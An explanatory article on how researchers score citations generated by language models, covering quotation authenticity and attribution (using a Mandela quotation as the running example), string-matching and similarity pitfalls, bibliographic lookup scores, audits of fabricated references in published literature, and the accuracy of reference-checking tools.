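# Scoring the citations that language models generate: authenticity, credibility, novelty and accurate attribution

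## What is scored when a model cites

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often support what they write with a quotation, a scholarly reference or a link to a web page. A generated citation is any quotation or reference to a source that a model produces. Some are exact and useful, but others name papers that don't exist or credit one person with another's words, and readers usually can't tell the difference by looking. Comparing several models can yield tens of thousands of citations, too many to check by hand, so researchers have built automatic scores for them. A single "accuracy" score would combine several different faults, which can be distinguished using one well-known sentence as an example.

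### One quotation and its possible faults

*QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a scheme for scoring the quotations that models generate, lists five candidate quotations to fill a gap in a paragraph about education. One of them is "Education is the most powerful weapon which you can use to change the world", often attributed to Nelson Mandela.

Mandela said something very close to it on at least two occasions. On 23 June 1990, he spoke at Madison Park High School in Boston and urged young Americans to get the best education they could, according to WBUR's *25 Years Ago Today, Nelson Mandela Delivered An Electrifying Speech In Boston* (2015). Barry Popik's *Education is the most powerful weapon we can use*, a web page that traces the phrase through old newspapers, reproduces a Boston Globe report of that day. The report closes the quotation marks after "which you can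 use" and before "to change the world", so the reporters may have been paraphrasing the ending. The Oxford Treasury of Sayings and Quotations prints all fourteen words, but notes that The New York Times had "weapon we will need" and that CBS News had a longer ending about preparing the young for leadership.

The best-documented text came thirteen years later. Mandela (2003), in *Lighting your way to a better future*, a speech at the launch of a South African education channel, called education "the most powerful weapon we can use to change the world", and his foundation's archive holds a verbatim transcript. The attribution to Mandela is therefore sound, but the popular wording rests on press reports. An evaluator who looks the sentence up in the Oxford collection will pass it, while one who checks it against the 2003 transcript will find "we" where the popular version has "which you".

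When a student asks a model for a Mandela quotation to use in an essay, the model may make up a sentence that sounds like him. It is not always possible to tell whether he said a line. "It always seems impossible until it's done" is attributed to him, but Africa Check's *Where is the Mandela quote in the most-liked tweet ever from?* (2017) calls its origin uncertain. The model may also attribute a real quotation to the wrong person. Many people credit Mandela with a passage about "our deepest fear", but the Nelson Mandela Foundation's *Introduction from the book*, the preface to an authorised collection of his quotations, explains that the American author Marianne Williamson wrote it.

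A real and correctly attributed quotation can still fail to support the claim it accompanies. If the essay states that spending on schools raises national income, Mandela's sentence is not evidence for that, because it only expresses a conviction about education. The model may also cite a poor source for the sentence, such as a page of inspirational sayings when a transcript exists. Editors at the Nelson Mandela Foundation handled thousands of requests to authenticate quotations and found that many of the quotations, often copied from websites, were wrong.

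The last fault is staleness, which can affect even an accurate quotation. Someone who has seen a sentence on a classroom wall gains little from reading it again in an essay. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the researchers who built QUILL, surveyed 964 people, who described an ideal quotation on scales from 0 to 10. They put its appropriateness at 9.1 and its novelty at 7.4, a preference the researchers sum up as "unexpected yet rational". The study was concerned with expressive writing, though, and a lawyer or a historian may well want the standard source because everyone knows it.

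### What counts as one citation

Evaluators score three kinds of unit. The first is a quotation, which is a string of words together with the person or work that the model credits. The second is a bibliographic reference, which describes a publication in separate fields. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) uses a program to find the strings in a model's answer that look like references and split each into authors, title, journal or venue, year and, where present, DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Splitting them matters because a reference can be right in one field and wrong in another. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's references led to a real paper as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, but named the correct authors less than half as often.

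A link to a passage is a marker or web address that follows a claim and points to the text meant to support it. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on models that write with evidence and found that 43% of the studies cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs, 12% single sentences and 2% individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. If a link points to a whole book, the reader may still have to search for the page, even when the book is the right one.

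What can go wrong also depends on the model's access to documents. A model that writes from memory assembles a reference from patterns that training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model first searches a collection or the web, then writes with the passages it finds included in its input. Other systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards. It found that retrieval contributed most to citation accuracy, and that citing afterwards covered about twice as many relevant sources in complex synthesis tasks.

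When a model cites from memory, it typically fails by citing a publication that does not exist. Naser asked ten commercial models, without search, for references in four academic fields. Depending on the model, between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the references had no close match in three bibliographic databases. Search lowers the risk but does not remove it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), systems with web access still fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The two ranges are not directly comparable because one is a share of references, the other is a share of web addresses, and the models differ.

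Retrieval also does not guarantee that an answer came from the retrieved passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by altering the evidence. The researchers took a fact that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, typically a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that used the passages would now give the false date, so one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Across six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The share was larger when the false date was further from the original, rising for a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.6% at two to five years off to 16.3% at more than a century off. The four models that cited regularly attached a citation to at least 89% of the claims they had answered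 from memory. Outside the experiment, the passage would normally agree with such a claim, so checking whether it supports the claim would not show whether the model had used it.

### QUILL and the names of the measures

QUILL tests only quotations. The evaluator gives the model a text with a marked insertion point, and the model must supply a quotation that suits the words on both sides. If the text names an author or a book, the quotation must come from that source. In one sample prompt, the words after the insertion point attribute the quotation to Confucius in the Analects.

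Xiao and colleagues test models on 600 such contexts, in Chinese and English, from seven areas that include law, diplomacy and everyday life. They collected quotations, searched the web for articles that contained them and extracted the surrounding text. A human writer therefore chose the answer to each gap, but that answer was already online and may have been in the training data of the models under test.

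The scheme needs a reference database, a collection of known quotations, texts or bibliographic records that an evaluator uses to check whether a cited item exists. QUILL's database holds 32,022 quotations: 16,393 in English, 7,519 in modern Chinese and 8,110 in classical Chinese. The English quotations come from the websites BrainyQuote, AZQuotes and Goodreads. Three annotators used search engines to check a random hundred quotations from each part and accepted 99, 97 and 98 of them. These results suggest that the database has few gross errors, but they are weaker evidence that it has few popular misquotations, because search engines return many copies of those too.

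QUILL has five criteria. The table sets them beside two further measures that they leave out, with one name for each.

| Measure | What it measures | Name in QUILL |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Whether the quoted words, or the cited work, exist in the record | Quotation authenticity |
| Source match | Whether the author and work credited are the ones the quotation comes from | Quotation credibility |
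| Contextual fit | Whether a quotation suits the text into which the model inserts it | Semantic matching |
| Fluency | Whether the whole passage still reads smoothly with the quotation in it | Semantic fluency |
| Novelty | How far a quotation or source departs from the familiar or predictable choice | Quotation novelty |
| Source quality | How trustworthy the cited source is | None |
| Support | Whether the cited passage backs the claim it accompanies | None |

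In QUILL, a quotation earns full marks for credibility when its real origin matches the author or work named in the surrounding text. The score does not measure source quality, the usual sense of "credibility", so a correctly attributed quotation from an untrustworthy source would also earn full marks.

An evaluator who has several of these scores must decide whether a high score on one can make up for failing another. Averaging the scores gives partial credit to a fabricated quotation that fits its paragraph well. The evaluator can instead use a gate, which gives zero to any item that fails even one test.

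### The tools behind the scores

Some measures need only a lookup. The others rely on a few standard tools from language research, and perplexity is the one that QUILL uses most. Perplexity is a number saying how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. For a text of *n* words, $w_1$ to $w_n$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

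where $P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The same number results from multiplying the probabilities, taking the *n*-th root and inverting it.

Take the last four words of the Mandela sentence, "to change the world", and suppose that a model that has read the rest gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.16, its fourth root is about 0.63, and the perplexity is 1.58. Now let the sentence end in "to repair the roof", with probabilities of 0.8, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.001. The product falls to 0.000004 and the perplexity rises to about 22. The model was then, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 22 equally likely words. (The formula that Xiao and colleagues print divides by one more than the number of words in the sum. That hardly matters for a long passage, but it would turn 1.58 into 1.44.)

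Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to compute it. Larger models tend to predict the same text more easily, which gives it a lower perplexity, so Xiao and colleagues average the values from two fixed models, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B, and recommend that other evaluators use the same pair. In QUILL, a low perplexity for the text after the quotation raises the score for contextual fit, but a low perplexity for the quotation itself lowers the score for novelty.

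Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a different tool, an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Given Mandela's 2003 speech, it should accept "Mandela called education a powerful weapon" and reject "Education raises national income". Such models take little compute to run, but they test only for entailment.

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's output on any criterion that an evaluator can put into a written instruction. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o grade quotations from 1 to 5 for novelty and for match with the context. Because these grades are also model output, evaluators need to compare them with human grades before relying on them. Zhang and colleagues calibrated theirs against expert ratings.

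Precision and recall summarize individual verdicts as two percentages. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. For example, an answer might make four claims and give five citations. One claim has two citations that jointly support it, two claims each have one citation that fully supports them, and the fourth claim has a citation to an irrelevant page. Precision is 80% because four of the five citations help, and recall is 75% because three of the four claims are fully supported. A model could raise its precision by citing only where it is sure, but its recall would drop because claims without citations count as unsupported.

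### How little is standard

These tools are common property, but researchers combine them in very different ways. In their 134 papers Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 distinct metrics, which they sorted into seven dimensions:

- attribution, meaning whether sources can back the text
- citation, meaning whether the text cites the right sources
- correctness
- linguistic quality
- preservation, meaning how much of a draft survives when a system revises it to fit the evidence
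- relevance to the user's request
- retrieval, meaning whether the search found the right documents

Novelty and source quality are not among the seven. Of the 19 evaluation frameworks the papers used, only ALCE and G-Eval appeared in more than one study. ALCE uses an entailment model to test whether cited passages support an answer, and G-Eval uses a judge model to grade qualities such as fluency and relevance. Only 13% of the papers aim to quote evidence, while 75% aim to cite it.

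Metrics with the same name can measure different things. One group of metrics calculates "precision" and "recall" from an entailment model's judgments, another from a list of correct sources drawn up in advance, and a third from exact matches with a reference answer. Two papers can therefore both report a recall of 75% without having measured the same thing. Perplexity also has more than one use. Schreieder and colleagues classify it under linguistic quality, as a sign of fluent prose, whereas QUILL also derives contextual fit and novelty from it. Schreieder and colleagues searched the literature in February 2025, so their counts would not reflect any agreement that researchers have reached since then.

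## Checking a quotation word for word

A program can check authenticity by searching a text for a string of words, which makes this measure look the easiest to automate. The evaluator still has to make several decisions before and after the search, and they can change a model's score by more than 20 percentage points.

### The steps in order

A complete check has six steps:

1. Choose the record to search, such as the document in the model's input, an edition of the cited work or a collection of known quotations.
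2. Normalise the quotation and the record, which means removing differences that do not matter, such as curly and straight quotation marks.
3. Search the record for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. Decide which departures from the record still count as a match, for instance an omission marked by an ellipsis.
5. Send the quotations that the search missed to a wider search, such as a web search engine.
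6. Have a person review whatever is still undecided.

A genuine quotation can fail the check if the wrong text is searched. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects traits of plants and animals and stores a quotation as evidence for each. A database query searched the source text for 5,427,588 of these quotations in about eleven minutes and found 90.12% of them word for word. Some of the others came from a field that the query did not cover, so they could not match even if they were genuine.

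A speech often has several records. *TimeStampEval* (2025) matches quotations from the official record of the US Congress to recordings of the speeches. It notes that the official text and a machine transcript of the same speech can differ. It also warns that a model may alter punctuation, contractions or a few words even when the prompt tells it to copy exactly.

Normalisation can also corrupt the text. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tests whether models accept wrong verse numbers for quotations from the Qur'an. An early clean-up step in that study was meant to remove brackets, but it also deleted the translators' explanatory words inside them, which the researchers had to restore. Stripping all punctuation is risky wherever numbers matter, since it turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg".

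### How QUILL scores authenticity

QUILL first looks for the quotation in its database. If it is there, the entry gives the author and source. If not, the evaluator searches Google Scholar and Baidu Scholar, and GPT-4o extracts the author and source from the results. The evaluator compares what the search engines returned, and a person settles any disagreement. The score is 1 if the quotation is real and 0 if it is not.

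Xiao and colleagues tested eleven models, all since superseded, whose average scores ranged from 0.46 for Llama2-7B-Chat to 0.79 for GPT-4o. Their own system scored 1.00, which was almost guaranteed because it takes its quotations from the same database they are checked against.

The scheme does not specify how closely a quotation must match the database entry. If the database holds only the popular version of Mandela's sentence, the wording of his 2003 speech would pass a loose rule but not an exact one. The database also has fewer variants than the websites it was drawn from. The researchers collected about 27,260 English quotations and kept about 60% of them, after removing very long ones and near-duplicates, especially where a long quotation contained a shorter one. If a model quotes a deleted version, the search engines have to confirm it.

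To test the extraction step, the researchers took 100 quotations per language from the database, searched for them on Bing and had GPT-4o extract the author or source. Its answers matched the database for 97% of the English quotations, 95% of the modern Chinese and 98% of the classical Chinese. With only 100 quotations, a 95% result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 89 to 98%. A larger problem is that the test used only known quotations. When a model invents a quotation, a search engine may return pages about the person the model credited, and GPT-4o might then extract that name. The test does not show how often a fabrication would pass this way.

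A sentence can match the database because it circulates under someone's name, even if that person never said it. If a quotation website wrongly lists the "our deepest fear" passage under Mandela, a model that repeats the error will pass a check against a database copied from that site. A genuine sentence from a letter that nobody has put online will score 0. Both errors favour models that repeat famous lines over models that quote obscure ones, so they do not cancel out when an evaluator compares models. A better database would record whether each entry comes from a transcript, a press report or only a website.

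### Exact, normalised and elided matches

When the model has the source in its input, the record is no longer in doubt, and the main decision is how to treat small departures from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Their program accepts three kinds of match:

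- An exact match agrees with the cited section character for character.
- A normalised match agrees once the program has converted both texts to lower case, standardised their quotation marks, dashes and spaces, and removed reference markers, list bullets and table markup.
- An elided match contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it all occur in the section in their original order. The program disregards pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

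The extra tiers hardly change the strongest models' scores. For example, claude-opus-5 goes from 99.5% exact to 100% compliant. But claude-haiku-4.5 rises from 44.8% to 69.0%, almost entirely through normalised matches, so a little under half of its inexact quotations differ from the source only in formatting. The tiers can also reverse a ranking, since gpt-4.1-mini leads claude-haiku-4.5 on exact matches (55.8% to 44.8%) but trails it under the full rule (66.2% to 69.0%).

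Elided matches need more caution than normalised ones, because an omission can change the meaning. Suppose a guideline reads "This drug is suitable for adults with diabetes but not for children under twelve", and a model quotes it as "This drug is suitable ... for children under twelve". The program would accept the quotation, because both pieces are long enough and occur in the right order. It would also accept "The starting dose is ... 500 mg ... once daily with food" where the guideline has 50 mg, because it does not check pieces shorter than ten characters, such as "500 mg". The rule also sets no limit on the distance between the pieces.

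These gaps probably had little effect on the clinical results, since elided matches made up at most 7.3% of any model's quotations. They would matter more for a model that uses ellipses often. An evaluator can close them by checking every piece, however short, and having a reader or a judge model review the omitted words. Rejecting all ellipses would be too strict, because people also use them to shorten interview quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) found that a model shortened interview material in this way, and all 21 quotations the researcher sampled could be traced to the data.

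### Misses that are not fabrications

A quotation that fails all these tests may still be close to the source. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions from retrieved articles and support their answers with excerpts. A program looked for each excerpt in the cited article, with and without ellipses. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the excerpts that the program didn't find into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The table gives each group as a percentage of all the excerpts from the model being tested, calculated from the study's cumulative figures.

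| Model | Exact | Matched with ellipsis | Formatting only | Paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.7 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 49.7 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 14.5 |

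DeepSeek V3.2 invents about 2% of its excerpts, though the first column alone could suggest almost a quarter. Mistral Small 4 does fabricate often. A paraphrase inside quotation marks is a misquotation, however faithful, so it should fail an authenticity test. But it misleads the reader less than an invented passage, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

The last three columns are less certain than the first two because they depend on a model's judgment. Kartáč and colleagues labelled 100 of the unmatched excerpts by hand, and Gemini agreed with them on 89. It recognised 16 of the 19 fabrications. Gemini also sorted its own unmatched excerpts along with those of its competitors, although it had few.

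The instructions to the model also matter. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, gave several models ten synthetic interviews and asked for education plans that included the parents' concerns in their own words. The prompt did not explicitly tell the models to copy those words exactly. A quotation counted as verbatim if it appeared in the transcript after a program standardised the characters and removed the spaces.

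By this test, GPT-5.4 quoted correctly in 15 of 32 cases (46.9%) and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in 13 of 32 (40.6%). When the researchers also ignored punctuation, both models reached 19 of 32 (59.4%). Ignoring punctuation is easier to justify here than in a medical guideline, because the commas in a transcript of speech come from the transcriber. Even with punctuation ignored, 13 of each model's quotations failed, while DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95.0% of its quotations verbatim under the same prompt.

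GPT-5.4's exact-match rate was 94.3% in the clinical study, 80.7% in the veterinary study and 46.9% in the Chinese one. The studies used different tasks, languages and matching rules, so none of these figures shows how accurately the model quotes in general.

### A similarity score that rejects perfect quotations

To allow for small slips, such as one changed word, an evaluator can replace the yes-or-no search with a similarity score and a cut-off. Python, a widely used programming language, comes with a tool for this called SequenceMatcher. According to Python's *SequenceMatcher Objects*, a page of the language's documentation, its ratio is

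$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of matching elements, here characters, and *T* is the total number of elements in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

The ratio compares the whole of one text with the whole of the other, so it penalises a short quotation for coming from a long passage. If a model copies 100 characters perfectly from a passage of 1,000, the result is

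$$\frac{2 \times 100}{100 + 1000} \approx 0.18$$

No 100-character quotation can score higher against that passage, so a cut-off above 0.18 rejects genuine and invented quotations alike.

Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, publish a rule of this kind. Their printed code calculates the ratio between the quotation and each retrieved passage and keeps the highest value. A quotation with 0.8 or more counts as exact, one between 0.5 and 0.8 as partial, and one below 0.5 as inaccurate. Because the code does not first cut the passages into shorter windows, a perfect quotation counts as exact only if the passage is no more than one and a half times as long as the quotation, and it counts as inaccurate if the passage is more than three times as long.

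The paper reports quotation accuracy of 35.8% to 49.2% for three small models. If the experiments ran the code as printed, these figures are probably too low, by an amount that depends on the lengths of the passages. False misses can also affect later decisions. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether a paper's contributions are new. The system needs a verified quotation to support a finding that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, and it automatically withdraws the finding if the quotation fails a SequenceMatcher check.

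SequenceMatcher can also score long texts wrongly. According to Python's documentation, when a sequence has at least 200 items, the tool treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of the sequence as junk. In a comparison by character, that includes most of the common letters. Terry Reedy, a Python developer, gives an example of two 200-character strings that differ only in their first character. They should score 0.995 but score 0.0. Setting `autojunk` to `False` turns this behaviour off.

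The remedy for the length problem is to start with an ordinary string search and accept the quotation at once if it is there. If it is not, the program slides a window of the quotation's length along the passage, one character at a time, and keeps the best score:

$$s(q,p) = \max_i \frac{2M(q,p_i)}{|q| + |p_i|}$$

where *q* is the quotation, *p* is the passage, $p_i$ is the stretch of the passage that begins at character *i*, and the bars stand for length. In the example there are 901 windows, and the one that contains the quotation scores 2 × 100 / 200 = 1. If the model had got five characters wrong, the best window would score about 0.95. Trying slightly longer and shorter windows as well allows for words that the model added or left out.

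Even a correctly calculated score does not distinguish a harmless change from a serious one. For example, the record might be the popular wording "the most powerful weapon which you can use to change the world", which has 12 words. If the score counts words instead of characters, Mandela's 2003 version, with "we" for "which you", matches on 10 of its 11 words and scores 20/23, or 0.87. The invented version "the most powerful weapon which you cannot use to change the world" matches on 11 of its 12 words and scores 22/24, or 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.9, the evaluator would reject what Mandela said and accept the opposite. Near matches therefore need a further check for changed negations, numbers and names.

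The right cut-off also depends on the purpose. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, count a model as having recalled a well-known text if more than half of the first 50 words match the original in the right order. That may be reasonable for studying what models memorise, but it would be far too lenient for checking authenticity, because up to 24 of the 50 words could be wrong. The best way to choose a cut-off is to try several on examples that people have labelled. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) did this for the titles of 115 cited works, and found that raising the cut-off from 80 to 90% reduced wrong acceptances from 24 to 8 and increased wrong rejections only from 1 to 3.

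### Translations, editions and short quotations

A translated quotation has no single correct wording. One of QUILL's sample prompts translates a saying of Confucius as "To do a good job, you must first sharpen your tools". In James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, the same saying is about a mechanic who wishes to do his work well. Both are recognisable translations, but a search for one will not find the other. This affects QUILL because its prompts ask for quotations in English even when the source is Chinese.

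A word-for-word search can wrongly reject a quotation from a translated text because translations differ. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), which checks what chatbots write about Islam, gives the example of a chatbot that quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" and cited verse 2:62 of the Qur'an. The translation used for the check has "There shall be no coercion in matters of faith". The checking system still recognised the verse as 2:256 and rejected the citation because the number was wrong. A string search would have rejected the quotation for its wording, even if the chatbot had given the right number. If the model names a translation, the evaluator should search that one. Otherwise it is safer to identify the passage by chapter and verse, or by its original text, and then have someone who reads both languages judge the English.

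Texts with a fixed edition are easier to check. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, verified quotations from the King James Bible by searching its full text for four-word fragments. This method can still match a quotation that has a mistake elsewhere, but finding a common fragment such as "it came to pass", which occurs hundreds of times in that translation, does not confirm the rest of the sentence. Requiring several fragments from the same verse would be a stronger test.

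Very short quotations have the same weakness. The study of interview analysis excluded quotations of one or two words when it compared the model's selection with a published one. QUILL asks models for quotations of 5 to 30 words, but even five ordinary words in a row can occur in many unrelated texts. An evaluator can count the different works that contain the string. If there are many, the match confirms that the words exist but not where the model's quotation comes from, and "too short to identify" is a more accurate verdict than a score of 1.

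## Checking that a cited work exists

A scholarly reference usually contains no quoted words to search for, so a program can only compare the publication details with records in bibliographic databases. If no record matches, the work may not exist, but the reference may also misdescribe a real work, the databases may lack it, or the program may have misread the reference. Evaluators who ignore these other explanations can overstate fabrication, in one case by a factor of more than a hundred.

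### From a reference to a record

A program first parses the reference into its fields. It then sends the title or DOI to databases such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which index scholarly works more broadly. It compares the reference with the closest records and counts a record as a match if the similarity meets a set cut-off.

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing publication. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdraws that figure because a parsing error had inflated it a hundredfold. The original program read the references from PDF files, where the space after a DOI often disappears, so it looked up DOIs with the next words attached. When those lookups failed, the program counted the cited works as nonexistent.

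For the corrected audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 652 were genuine works that the new program verified automatically, and 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables and captions. None of the 939 was a fabrication. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the old program had extracted nothing.

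An evaluator who tests a model directly can avoid PDFs and ask for references in a fixed format, but some answers will still be unreadable. If the evaluator drops those answers, as is common, the fabrication rate covers only the answers that followed the format.

### Scoring a garbled reference

Naser looks up each reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and gives the best match a score from 0 to 100:

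$$\text{score} = 100\,(0.6\,J + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

*A* measures the overlap in authors' surnames, allowing for shortened author lists, and *Y* measures agreement on the year. *J* is the Jaccard similarity of the titles, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference is "confirmed" if it scores 80 or more, "probable" if it scores 65 to 79, and hallucinated if it scores lower.

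For example, a 2021 conference paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", by Kenny and Keane, from 2019. The real paper, by the same authors at the same conference, is "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", with a subtitle about methods of weighting features. The matching authors and year score the full 40 points. If hyphenated words count as one, the cited title has 6 words and the real one, with its subtitle, has 19. They share only "twin-systems", "using" and, from the subtitle, "for", so *J* is 3/22, or 0.14, which adds 8 points. The total is 48, so the rule would classify this reference as hallucinated although the paper exists.

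İlter classified "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" as fabricated. The citation resembles a real 2022 paper about models' biases on right and wrong, and uses the surnames of three of its authors. The real title has 15 words and begins "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases". The two titles share 4 of 18 distinct words, so *J* is 0.22 and the score is 53 if the shortened author list gets full marks. A real paper scored 48, so no cut-off can accept that paper and reject this fabrication.

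The weights also explain why many genuine references are rated only "probable". Even with the right authors and year, a reference needs a title *J* of at least 0.67 to score 80. If a model omits a subtitle containing half the title's words, *J* is 0.5 and the reference scores 70. But a reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores 80 and passes, so a "confirmed" reference may still contain wrong details.

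*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that also combines several similarities into one score, but it classes scores of 60 to 79 as partial matches. It would therefore class a reference with 62 points as a partial match, while the previous scheme would class it as hallucinated. Its developers tested it on 100 citations already known to be hallucinated. This test can measure how many fabrications the checker catches, but not how often it flags genuine works.

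### The same program on two kinds of reference

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared only titles. It measured similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, and required a similarity above 0.9 for a match. If the databases had no match, the program searched the web and then had a language model parse the reference again.

Researchers asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 references from the answers. Their program classified 50.29% as invalid, with rates ranging from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked 400 of the "invalid" verdicts by hand and found that 392 were correct. All 400 of the "valid" verdicts they sampled were also correct.

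The researchers then ran the program on about 2.2 million references in 56,381 published conference papers. It flagged 2,530, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them. Only 739 (29%) were invalid, while 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

The program wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the acceptable references in published papers, against roughly 2% of those from the models. False alarms still outnumbered correct flags in the papers because so few of the references there were invalid, whereas about half of the models' references were.

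Xu and colleagues also checked 400 published references that the program had accepted and found no invalid ones. However, a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of invalid references of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, the program would have missed some 16,000 invalid references among 2.2 million, more than twenty times the number they found.

### Two audits of the published literature

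Two larger audits appeared in May 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published one in The Lancet. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

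*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. The Lancet team worked only with PubMed Central, whose references often carry a DOI or a PubMed number. Their program looked up each identifier and compared the registered title with the cited one. If the titles differed, it searched for the cited title in other databases. A mismatch is positive evidence that something is wrong with a particular reference, so the team could count individual fabrications after filtering and manual checks. They found 4,046 among about 97.1 million references with identifiers.

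The four collections had different formats, so Zhao and colleagues could not rely on identifiers and searched for titles instead. A missing title is much weaker evidence that a reference is fabricated. At first, 4.9% of the references had no match. The share fell to 1.54% after a language model had removed non-academic sources and repaired badly parsed titles, and a search of Google Scholar had confirmed some of the rest. Some references had gone unmatched even before anyone wrote papers with language models, so many of the remaining ones were genuine. The researchers used the share from those earlier years as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to hallucination. This method gives a rate for a whole collection but cannot identify which references are fabricated.

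By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv had 3,353 hallucinated references that month, which at 0.39% implies about 860,000 references in all. They found that many papers contained a few hallucinated references each. That pattern would not fit if 0.39% were the share of papers, because arXiv received about 21,500 papers in an average month of the study, and 0.39% of those is only about 84 papers, each with some 40 invented references.

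The audits' counts differ widely where they overlap. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet team found in more than three years of the archive's open-access papers. The Lancet method probably misses most fabrications, since an invented work often has no identifier to look up. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet audit's validation estimated precision but not recall, so its count is best read as a minimum.

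The baseline method would overestimate hallucination if authors had begun to cite more works that databases index late or not at all. It can also underestimate hallucination, because it accepts any title that several papers have cited according to Google Scholar, including a fabricated one that other authors have copied. Zhao and colleagues found growing numbers of works that appear in Google Scholar only as citations.

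### What a flag is worth

An evaluator can use an existing checker to get a verdict on each reference. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 good and 33 bad.

| Tool | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Good, accepted | Good, flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 94% | 52% |
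| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 55% | 72% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 73% | 25% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 97% | 49% |

Sensitivity is the share of bad references that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of good ones that it accepts. RefChecker flags 32 of 33 bad references, but it also flags 36 of 71 good ones. HalRef flags good references slightly more often than bad ones (75% against 73%), so on this sample its flags don't help identify bad references.

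The value of a flag also depends on how common fabrication is. If π is the share of references that are fabricated, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

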